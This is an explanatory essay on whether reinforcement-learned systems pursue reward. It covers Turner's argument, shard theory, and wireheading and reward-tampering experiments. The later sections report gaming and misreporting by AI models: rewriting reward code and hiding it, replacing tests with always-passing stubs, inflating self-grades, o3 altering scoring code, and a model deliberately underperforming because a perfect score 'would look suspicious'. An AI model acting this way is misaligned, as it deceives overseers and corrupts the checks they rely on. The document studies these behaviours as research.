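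Few of Turner's critics disputed his logical point, but some objected that it was old. Evan Hubinger had described on the podcast AXRP in 2021 how the goals of a learned model could differ from the goals that people used to select it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper behind that interview, had already made Turner's basic argument, according to co-authors who replied to him. There is a separate dispute about whether other researchers had absorbed the argument.

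Turner also claimed that realistic reward functions don't specify goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, but he thinks of a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, which a designer should judge by the habits it builds. Designers often give small rewards for partial progress, such as when the robot carries rubbish towards the bin, even though they don't think carrying rubbish around is good in itself.

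The opposite convention is common in the field. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) holds that the reward signal specifies the agent's goals, and gives the example of a solar-panel controller whose reward combines the energy it gathers with the cost of its own computing. That reward ranks outcomes sensibly, so Turner's claim is too sweeping if it means that no reward function expresses what its designer wants. The claim is more defensible as a warning that the system may not adopt the designer's ranking.

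### Pizza, cocaine and evolution

Turner's most contested claim was his prediction that trained systems would not mainly pursue reward. He began with the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that seeing your friends would be fun or that the shop was nearby, even though these thoughts aren't about reward. If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have been strengthened, and enough such evenings could make you care mainly about reward.

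Turner then described a robot much like ours, whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. He called the button a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Training has strengthened the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish. When the robot later works out what the button does, it has no routine that favours pressing it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

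Turner admitted a weakness in the pizza example in a footnote. If people had to choose between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, he expected most to choose the pleasure. If pleasure is the counterpart of reward, then by his own test most people would be reward optimisers about pizza. He thought people were only weakly motivated in this way and cared about other things more.

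Mathematical convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the learner explores everything. These theorems seem to support the view that reward is the agent's goal rather than just an update signal. Turner replied with the example of cocaine that is enormously rewarding to take but available only on the other side of the world. An algorithm that meets the conditions of the theorem assigns a high value to having the drug, then to being near it, then to boarding the plane, until it makes the trip. Real people don't cross the world for a drug they have never tried. Turner also pointed out that a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

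He also compared training with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who care about food and friends and often choose not to have children. So selecting for something doesn't always produce a creature that pursues it. Selection also acts on everything that goes along with the thing selected. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as it selects for reward.

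### Chiselling and breeding

Turner compared reward to a chisel that cuts "cognitive grooves" into an agent. Later in 2022, Sam Ringer restated part of Turner's argument with a different image in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. He compared reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. People tend to explain it instead as giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, but in Ringer's version the breeding eventually produces a dog that sits on command without any dog ever getting a biscuit.

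The breeding metaphor helped Ringer understand an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the left, the agent still ran right. Ringer had at first thought of the agent as wanting the coin and then, mysteriously, wanting something else. The result is no longer mysterious if reward selects behaviour, because training had favoured running towards the coin and running to the right equally.

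Someone who thinks of reward as a chisel will study the training history and ask which habits were active when the reward came. Someone who thinks of training as breeding is more likely to ask which system would earn the most reward, and that question leads fairly quickly to a system that pursues reward itself. Turner considered reasoning like a breeder useful mainly for thinking of possible failures, which then need to be checked against what training actually does to the network.

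The chisel metaphor is misleading because a chisel only removes material. Turner's original essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but he revised the wording a few months later because an update can do more than strengthen what is already there. A developer who rewards tidy rooms also doesn't know what the network will come to represent, while a sculptor usually knows what shape the stone will take.

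The breeding metaphor misleadingly suggests that training selects from a population of models. REINFORCE adjusts a single network in small steps, which limits the networks it can reach. One reader of *Models don’t get reward* objected that training might never reach a model that pursues reward, even if that model would score very highly, if all the models near it score badly. The metaphor also leaves out how a system might change its own goals by thinking about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names reflection and deliberation as the most important omission from its own account of how selection shapes motives.

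Ringer made the stronger claim that a model's learned goal would obviously never be to get more reward, because the model doesn't see the reward. Neither image implies this. Many models don't see it, but the solar panel controller receives the reward as part of its observations. A network can also form a goal about something it has never observed directly, as people do when they want to be remembered after they die.

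Even on his own account, bad outcomes remain possible. If a person approves of a misleading answer, training makes misleading answers more common, even if the model has no goals. Training may also favour a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the person's approval, which gives it a motive to deceive. A developer would look for the first problem in the grading records, but the second might leave no trace there if the deception always worked.

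### Why selection might favour reward-seekers

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, gave the main objection in a reply to Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should eventually favour the reward-seeking policy. He found the comparison with people unconvincing because a lot happens in human brains besides a search for high reward.

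*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* illustrates this objection with a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests, some of which are wrong. An agent that only wants to write correct code will fail the wrong tests, while an agent that wants reward will work out how to pass them. Suppose that 4% of tests are wrong and that the network relies on each motive half the time. The average reward is then 0.96 for the first motive and 1 for the second, and our formula gives changes of about −0.01 and +0.01 respectively. These changes are small, but they continue to favor the reward-seeking motive for as long as the tests stay wrong.

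Steven Byrnes thought Christiano had given too little weight to limited exploration. Christiano replied that limited exploration would favour the task over reward only if the two coincided perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Byrnes answered with a case in which they coincide closely in a learner's first few experiences. The agent may then come to want the task, the reward or some of each, and he thought it hard to predict which. If it mostly wants the task and is clever enough to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants, like his agent that leaves the wire alone.

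How an agent can best protect its goals also depends on when it is updated. Byrnes imagined creatures with a genetic desire for raspberries to be eaten. If this desire can change only through evolution, the creatures should do what evolution rewards and have many descendants, who will inherit the desire and eat raspberries. But if a creature's brain updates during its life, it should avoid addictive drugs, which would replace its interest in raspberries. Turner's robot is in the second position, and it protects its love of clean floors by refusing to press the button. A model that is updated only after an episode is closer to the first, and if it understood this, it might seek reward during training to protect a goal unrelated to reward.

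This makes selection by itself a poor guide to motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of system that could all get the maximum score in training. One wants reward or something close to it, another wants influence later on and earns reward as a means to it, and a third has a set of narrower motives that together happen to cover every case. Which of them appears also depends on how likely each was beforehand. As in the first row of our table, many current models probably finish training without certain hacks that would have earned reward, according to the essay, because they never tried them.

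A patchwork has a further disadvantage when training is varied. A habit of balancing brackets is reinforced only when the model writes code, whereas a habit of working out what the grader will reward can help with code, essays and mathematics. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that widely applicable patterns of thought may gain an advantage this way. Turner conceded much the same in 2022, but added that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

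### Planners, and learners inside learners

Turner's prediction is weakest for systems that search for reward while they run. He accepted that AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser, would pursue reward. A much simpler example is best-of-N sampling, which Huang and colleagues describe as drawing N responses from a language model and returning the one with the highest reward. The network that generates the responses may not pursue reward, but the whole system selects for it every time someone uses it.

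Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has studied dopamine, argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that chooses actions by estimating future reward will pursue reward, and will do so more strictly as its estimates improve. In his view, people do this too, but badly, and that is why they refuse Nozick's experience machine. Herd's conclusion depends on the agent's learned value function being accurate in the unfamiliar situations where it might press a button to get reward. Turner suspected that the crucial factor was how much of an agent's computation goes into search when it chooses an action.

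The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that Turner's prediction can fail even when restricted to policy-gradient algorithms, because such an algorithm can train a network that contains its own learning process. For example, a simple network trained with REINFORCE to choose between two levers learns to pull left when only the left one gives a reward. If its weights are then frozen and the levers swapped, it keeps pulling left. But if a network with memory receives its past rewards as input and is trained through many such swaps, it will abruptly switch sides after a few failures, even with its weights frozen.

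Suppose that the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the chance the levers have just swapped is one in 500. Each failure on the lever that had been good multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The probability of a swap is about 34% after four failures and 67% after five, so a network that has learned to estimate these odds well changes levers after the fifth. REINFORCE does not do this calculation itself and only strengthened networks that behaved as if they were doing it.

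This refutes any claim that a policy-gradient algorithm can't produce a system that tracks reward. The network isn't quite a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, though, because pulling the lever that pays out is the whole task, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward. Testing which of the two it pursues would require a third lever that raised the recorded reward without paying anything out.

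### Shards and a maze

Turner's way of thinking led him and Quintin Pope to shard theory, which *Shard Theory* describes as a research programme on how the schedule of reinforcement relates to the values an agent learns. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) defines shards as influences on decisions that reinforcement has built up and particular contexts activate. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward in your brain, your brain strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time you acquire a friendship shard that becomes active when friends are around. An interview with Pope for AXRP (2023) considered whether very capable AI might likewise be a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

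The theory's best-known test used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes with a square where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

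If context activates the network's goals, features of the maze should predict the network's choice. Three distances predicted it correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps to reach it, so the network seemed more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby, even with a wall in the way.

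Mini and colleagues then found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 grids of internal numbers tracked the cheese's location. They replaced the numbers in those grids with numbers from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacement numbers came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. They could often send the network to a spot they chose by raising just one of 32,768 numbers, though this did not work for every spot.

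These results support Turner's claim that a reward function doesn't describe the goals of the system it trains. The network received reward for reaching cheese, and it learned an attraction to cheese, an attraction to a corner, and a rule of thumb for choosing between them. The results provide little evidence about whether trained systems pursue reward, because the network could see only the maze and could get reward only by reaching the cheese.

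It's also unclear how closely a maze-running agent resembles a person or a more capable machine. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, which can make people's learned values depend less on the particular occasion. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls the theory incomplete rather than wrong. It suggests that a shard that plans would take control of the rest, but notes that a review by Lawrence Chan lists this takeover among the theory's own assumptions. If a planning shard does take over, a patchwork of habits may be only a stage, and the important question is which shard learns to plan first.

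### What a language model already knows

In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking wouldn't become a system's main motive. It would have to take hold early in training, before other motives, when the agent doesn't yet know what reward is. He compared asking why the agent doesn't think "putting this away will lead to reward" to asking why an agent in a blue room doesn't think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue". People similarly come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

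By 2025 Turner had withdrawn the argument. He had been picturing a robot with a button, and had mentioned in the original essay that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. A language model is first trained on a huge amount of text, including descriptions of reward, graders and AI systems that will do anything for a high score. Turner now accepts that such a model can have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and that training can reinforce them.

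Of the three actions, reading can move reward-seeking from the first row to the second by raising its starting probability, while the update formula stays the same. A robot that knows nothing about reward may have a one-in-a-million chance of acting on a plan to get it. A model that has read thousands of discussions of how graders work might consider what its grader wants in one attempt out of a hundred, and wherever doing so leads to more reward than average, the update makes it more common.

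The same reading also makes other motives more likely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current models have to understand human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at a very early stage, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models want. Evolution, by contrast, shaped our ancestors' desires before any of them had a concept of genetic fitness. Still, a model can understand honesty or reward without caring about either.

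Turner still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly pursue reward, though he thinks such systems are more likely than he did in 2022. Models know the concept of reward, and he worries that they have also absorbed a stereotype of clever AI as always pursuing it, which they may act out once they think of themselves as clever AI.

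## Experiments in which learners can alter their own reward

Turner expects ordinary training to produce systems that mostly leave their reward mechanism alone, while Cohen expects sufficiently advanced agents to seize it. Researchers can test such predictions on a small scale by giving a learner a way to raise its own reward and observing how training changes its behavior. In an early experiment from 2018, researchers deliberately tried to produce an addicted learner.

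### A snake that eats drugs

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the video game Snake, in which a snake grows when it eats a seed and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. They added a second food, which they called a drug. A seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer. The weaker of two drugs gave 30 and added four squares, while the stronger gave 120 and added eight, on a grid of only 64 squares. In a comparison condition, the drug had no effect.

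The agents whose drug did nothing scored best. Those with an active drug levelled off at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but that difference wasn't significant.

Behzadan and colleagues describe addiction as chasing short-term reward at the expense of the long-run total. Their formula defines something else. It counts an agent as addicted if the drug leaves it with worse prospects than the alternative but still has the higher value overall:

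120 + γV(after drug) > 20 + γV(after seed)

The value of each choice already includes all the reward that the agent expects later. Suppose the drug gives an immediate reward of 120 and the seed gives 20, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent can expect a further 50 after the drug and 100 after the seed. The drug is then worth 120 + 0.9 × 50 = 165, and the seed is worth 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110. If the agent's estimates are accurate, it gets the highest return it can by eating the drug, so it has made no mistake by the standard of its own reward.

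The experiment didn't really test the formula either. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition under which addiction is certain to appear, and reported that the stronger drug met it. But on their grid, the condition requires a drug worth more than 55 seeds, and theirs was worth six. Addiction could still appear below that level, but the formula doesn't predict it.

The design also leaves out the feature that made Redish's model a model of addiction, a drug that produced a prediction error learning could never cancel. The snake's drug gives an ordinary reward, which the learner can come to predict as a monkey learns to predict juice. The snake also can't alter the mechanism that calculates its reward. It eats a food that the game rewards highly, which is what we would expect under any framing, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that more random exploration might have helped the agents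 escape this behavior. The experiment uses the vocabulary of drugs but otherwise gives the drug framing little support.

A recent experiment comes closer to addiction. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models on tasks about money while a display showed what each choice would pay. The models learned to chase the displayed payoff even when this meant failing the real task, including in subjects they hadn't trained on. When the researchers rewrote the display, the models' choices followed it. If the display showed a payoff for an unsafe action, the models chose it over a safe one that they otherwise always took. Models that never saw the display during training stayed honest, which fits the drug framing's claim that exposure comes first. But when Che and Wu hid the display, the models went back to the safe action, whereas an addict whose supply disappeared would be expected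 to go looking for it.

### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly have language models judge their own answers. If the judgement becomes the reward, the model controls its reward completely. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting worked out what an ideal agent would do in that position, then trained two small models to see how they behaved.

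Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that one action is always available and sets the reward to 1, while honest work earns at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. An agent that takes the controlling action at every step has a return of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

and no behaviour can beat that. If the agent does one step of honest work and then behaves perfectly for ever after, its return is at most

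r_task + γ / (1 − γ)

Since 1 / (1 − γ) equals 1 + γ / (1 − γ), the agent loses at least 1 − r_task by taking the honest step. If the best honest work earns a reward of 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8.

The result no longer depends on the discount γ. Cohen's agent had to plan far ahead for it to be worth testing who controlled the camera. Writing its own grade benefits an agent immediately, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward should do it. The proof covers the best policy, but not whether training will find it.

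Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE under three conditions:

- An outside measure of accuracy set the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward.

The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The prompts were the same whether or not the self-grade counted, so a difference between the two conditions should come from control over the reward.

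When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20.

| | Self-grade minus accuracy, when the grade is the reward | Self-grade minus accuracy, when the grade doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Film reviews | 0.20 | Near zero or negative |

More than half of the inflation on summaries was therefore there without any incentive. Control over the reward added about 0.37.

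Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their own scores more on ambiguous tasks because honest work has a lower expected reward there. The difference may also have more mundane causes. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't overrate its accuracy by more than 0.20. And "accuracy" on summaries was measured with ROUGE, which counts overlaps with the wording of a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from ROUGE underrating the summaries.

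Once the self-grade was the whole reward, no update favoured an accurate summary over a poor one, so the result doesn't show that the models chose reward over the task. High grades were probably common from the start, since the models graded generously even when grades didn't count, and training therefore had plenty of them to strengthen. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward, but only the grade affected the reward, and Mistral had probably just kept a skill it already had.

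We would expect all of this under the update framing. A planner would also have given itself full marks, so the experiment can't rule one out, but the results can be explained without assuming that the model worked out where its reward came from. The models were small, and they could tamper with their reward just by writing a high number. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because it expects people to use them in deciding whether to release it.

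### A button that relieves every need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, kept a reward for the task and limited what tampering could earn. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, and a little less the longer it takes.

To help the agent along, Metoyer added a second reward modelled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive is the sum of their squares,

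D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

which is 0.75 at the start. The agent's reward at each step is the amount by which D falls, and it is negative when D rises. Metoyer then turned an action that otherwise did nothing into a button that sets all three needs to zero.

Suppose the agent presses the button straight away. D falls from 0.75 to 0, so the agent earns 0.75. The needs then start growing again. If each grows by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves them, after 16 steps they stand at 0.1 and D is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 along the way in small negative rewards, and a second press only earns that 0.03 back. Over a whole episode, the values in between cancel:

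(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

Discounting can't raise the limit. However often the agent presses, it can't earn more than 0.75 in total unless it reaches the goal.

An agent that finishes the task can earn about twice as much. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal that included one or two presses and had a discounted return of at least 1.46. The best policy does tamper, pressing at the start and sometimes again just before it reaches the goal.

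Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and they rarely learned to finish the task when they had the button. They solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. The DoorKey agents with the button ended up with a return of about 0.7, less than half of what was available. Since the reward favoured finishing the task, the failure was in how the agents learned.

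These agents' behaviour was close to random, unlike that of Olds's rats, which pressed their pedal over and over. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the typical DoorKey run, and choosing evenly among all seven actions gives 1.95. An agent acting entirely at random would press the button on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster.

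Most of these agents never formed a habit of reaching the goal, unlike an addict, who drops old habits for the drug. All but one of the 80 reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 30,000 of two million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task before declining.

Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and probably collects most of the 0.75 without learning. Relief follows every press immediately, while the agent rarely reaches the goal. PPO rescales the rewards in each batch, so the frequent relief may have outweighed the occasional success.

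A penalty of 0.1 per button press fixed the problem. The agents solved DoorKey in all 20 runs, although in seven of them they still pressed the button at least once per episode on average. With a penalty of 0.01, they solved it in only three. Metoyer had expected the higher penalty to fail too, with three successes. It may have worked partly because 91 random presses would subtract 9.1 from the agent's reward, far more than it could earn from everything else.

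The planner, who would have pressed once or twice and gone on to the goal, is a poor match for these agents, and the addict is not much better. The update framing at least focuses on the mixture of rewards that the training program actually received, but it didn't make forecasting easy. Metoyer registered predictions before most of the experiments, and nine of the 23 hypotheses failed. The results also come from two small grid worlds and one algorithm, PPO. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that controls how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for policies this random.

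Larger learners can get stuck in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. Training raised the visible reward without improving the hidden score, because the models settled on strategies that brought reward early and stopped finding safer ones. Adjusting the prompts or encouraging more random behaviour didn't solve this. In one of these worlds, though, the unsafe shortcut earned more of the reward that training was maximising, so a better learner would have taken it too, whereas in DoorKey a better learner would have reached the goal.

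### Rewriting the reward code

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a language model that learns minor forms of cheating will go on to rewrite its own reward. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", they trained a model on a sequence of tasks that each allowed some form of cheating. Early in the sequence, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. Later it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then tested the model on a task it had never trained on, in which it had access to the code that calculated its reward.

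The model rarely changed its reward code. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports that it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. Turner has put the count at 8 in about 33,000. That is close to the number of concealed cases, so he may have been counting something narrower.

Turner counts this as a success for his prediction. Even after training that pushed it towards cheating, the model almost never exploited the reward function it had access to, though the flaw was obvious. A system whose main goal was reward would surely have exploited it more than once in 700 trials.

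People who worry about tampering point out that nobody had rewarded the model for rewriting its reward code. It extended what it had learned from milder cheating to something more serious, and it sometimes hid what it had done. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, also stress that neither retraining the model not to game its tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They still rate the experiment as weak evidence, because the sequence of tasks was artificial and might never arise in ordinary training.

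Both sides can cite the result as support because Turner's prediction is about what a trained system mainly pursues, while the worry is about whether tampering can appear without direct training. A few dozen cases are enough to show that it can. The result fits the pleasure framing worst, since under that framing a system should take the reward as soon as it understands how. The teaching framing is consistent with a model that usually does the task as intended, but it explains the concealment less well.

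The low rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because training could reinforce even rare tampering. At 0.14%, a batch of 10,000 attempts would include about 14 cases. Denison and colleagues measured the rate in a held-out task, so we can't tell from their count what would have happened if each of those cases had led to an update.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied tampering that does lead to updates. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their answers, without suggesting that they should. The models began rewriting the tests from the first step. At first this mostly failed, because the new tests contained checks that the models' own answers couldn't pass. After about ten steps the models turned to solving the problems honestly, but many were too hard. After about 25 steps they went back to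 rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with lines that only printed a message. These new tests always passed and soon dominated training.

Coding models often write tests alongside their answers, so the early rewrites may not have been attempts to cheat. If so, reward turned a harmless habit into tampering.

The models' tampering depended heavily on how much reward they could get from honest work. Given easier problems, one model, Phi-4-mini, kept solving them and never went back to tampering, while the other, Llama-3.2-3B, solved fewer and did go back. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models went back to tampering sooner. The update formula predicts this, because the average reward stays low while honest success is rare.

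Wu and Tang also looked inside the models for patterns of activity associated with shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut pattern tracked the tampering most closely. This is only a correlation, but it fits a model that has learned an easy way through the task better than one plotting against its grader.

### How the learner meets the option

The four main experiments differ most in what the learner had to know before it could raise its reward.

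| Experiment | Access to the reward | When the learner meets the option | Need to foresee the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake with a drug | None; it can only eat a food that the game rewards highly | In its first random moves | None |
| Self-graded answers | Complete; the grade it writes is the reward | In its first answer | None; a high grade pays at once |
| DoorKey with a button | Partial; it can reset the needs that determine part of the reward | By chance, within its first few dozen steps | None; relief follows each press |
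| Editable reward code | Complete; it can rewrite the calculation | Only after training on milder cheating | Some, unless it edits the code out of habit |

In the three experiments where an agent could find the option to alter its reward by acting randomly and the payoff was immediate, it didn't need foresight. These experiments can show how training reinforces a way of getting reward, but they provide little evidence about how a planner that has never tried it would behave. Denison and colleagues' model came closest to being such a planner, and it tampered least. But the comparison is confounded, because their model was also far more capable than a Snake player and had learned a great deal about acceptable behaviour before the experiment began.

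None of these learners closely resembles Cohen's agent, which accepts a loss now to gain control later. In every experiment here, trying the option caused little or no initial loss, except where Metoyer penalized pressing the button. A fairer test of that kind of planning would use a capable model that has read how its reward works but has never tampered with it, and tampering would bring a large loss at first and a gain only much later. If the model tampered anyway, past reinforcement of tampering couldn't explain why.

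## Whether trained language models aim at their grader

Commercial language models already cheat on programming tasks, even when no one has given them a reward they can edit. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks and under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could read the scoring code for the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference. It sometimes altered that code and sometimes looked for an answer that the scoring program had already computed.

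Newer models still cheat on tests, and Højmark and colleagues recount two cases from 2026. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

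### Cheating without a goal

Alex Turner argues that cases like these are specification gaming, and that a model can game its tasks without valuing reward. Rewarding code that passes tests can train a model into a habit of hard-coding the expected outputs, much as rewarding points trained the boat-race agent to drive in circles. The trained model may keep doing this for a user who gives it no reward, which would be odd if it wanted reward but is normal for a habit.

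This explanation covers a lot of cheating, perhaps most of it. It fits Claude Mythos Preview less well, because the model took into account that its work might be checked and lowered its score in case somebody was watching, which the boat never did. This behavior doesn't show what the model was aiming for. It might have been aiming for reward and predicted that getting caught would lose it the reward, or it might have been aiming to stay in use. It might also have just learned from its training text what people who cheat tend to do next.

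In scenarios designed to bring out open discussion of graders, Højmark and colleagues found that two saved copies of o3 from partway through its training mentioned their grader in 30% to 32% of attempts. The copies finished with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of it. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data attached to the request described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

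Models can also represent graders internally without writing about them. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader. The model then behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation had been helping it score. This doesn't show that the model was aiming for reward, since a conscientious student can also do better by knowing what examiners look for without studying for the sake of marks.

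### Teaching a model two opposite beliefs

New information about the grader should help distinguish a model's habits from its goals. A model that writes loops out of habit should keep writing them after learning that the grader marks them down, but a model that aims to please the grader should stop.

The obvious way to deliver the news is to put it in the prompt, but capable models are suspicious of what they find there. Faced with a stated conflict between users and a grader, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because that was what graders would reward. GPT-5.5 also took the conflict for a test and wrote its code in the users' style. As a reliable measurement such experiments are "bound to fail", according to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a short account of the same project. They changed the model's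 beliefs by further training instead, in four steps:

1. They picked a harmless choice that comes up constantly in programming, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. They generated about 4,600 invented documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions, and as many in which another party, such as users, prefers loops. The documents included style guides, training manuals and meeting transcripts. None of them showed a model adopting either style, so the model couldn't just copy one.
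3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a mirror-image set, in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. They gave both copies programming tasks with no reminder of the documents, and counted the comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate(comprehensions, if the grader likes them and users don't) − rate(comprehensions, if users like them and the grader doesn't)

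If the copies use comprehensions in 90% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 60 points. The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that sides with users.

The test includes an opposing party because an earlier version without one failed. The team had trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders. When it read that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leaders must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions. An honest assistant might likewise read what the grader likes and guess that users like it too, but it can't if it has also read that users want the opposite.

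Percentage points mislead when a habit is almost universal or almost absent, so the team mostly reports differences in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 1% to 9% is a difference of 2.3 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 58%, also 8 points, is a difference of only 0.3.

To check the method on models with known goals, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was slightly wrong about the version trained to please users, which appeared to lean towards the grader. The team attributes this to that version rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users hadn't worked well. That explanation is plausible,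 but the team offered it after seeing the results.

### One training run, early and late

The main experiment used four of the saved copies of o3 from a training run aimed at capability. Each copy needed 36 rounds of further training, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions.

Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on the model, relative to that of users, leaders and EU law, grew between the earliest copy and the latest. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leaders, the results changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later copies had just become better at absorbing invented documents, because they should then have responded more strongly to every party. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and on the task where the model has to break a promise to finish, but inconsistent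 on two other sets of programming tasks.

After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, the late copy broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as it had before reading any invented documents. Only documents saying that honesty scores well changed its behaviour much, cutting the rate to 9%. We would expect this from a model that already assumed its grader rewarded finishing the task, which is a sensible assumption in a training run aimed at capability.

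The early copy's rates, 40% and 24%, were both well below its starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that thousands of documents about honesty and promises made honesty more prominent whichever side the grader took. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. It is 16 points in the early copy and 78 in the late one, or 0.7 and 4.2 in log-odds. Another test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also gave a small gap in the early copy and a large one in the late copy.

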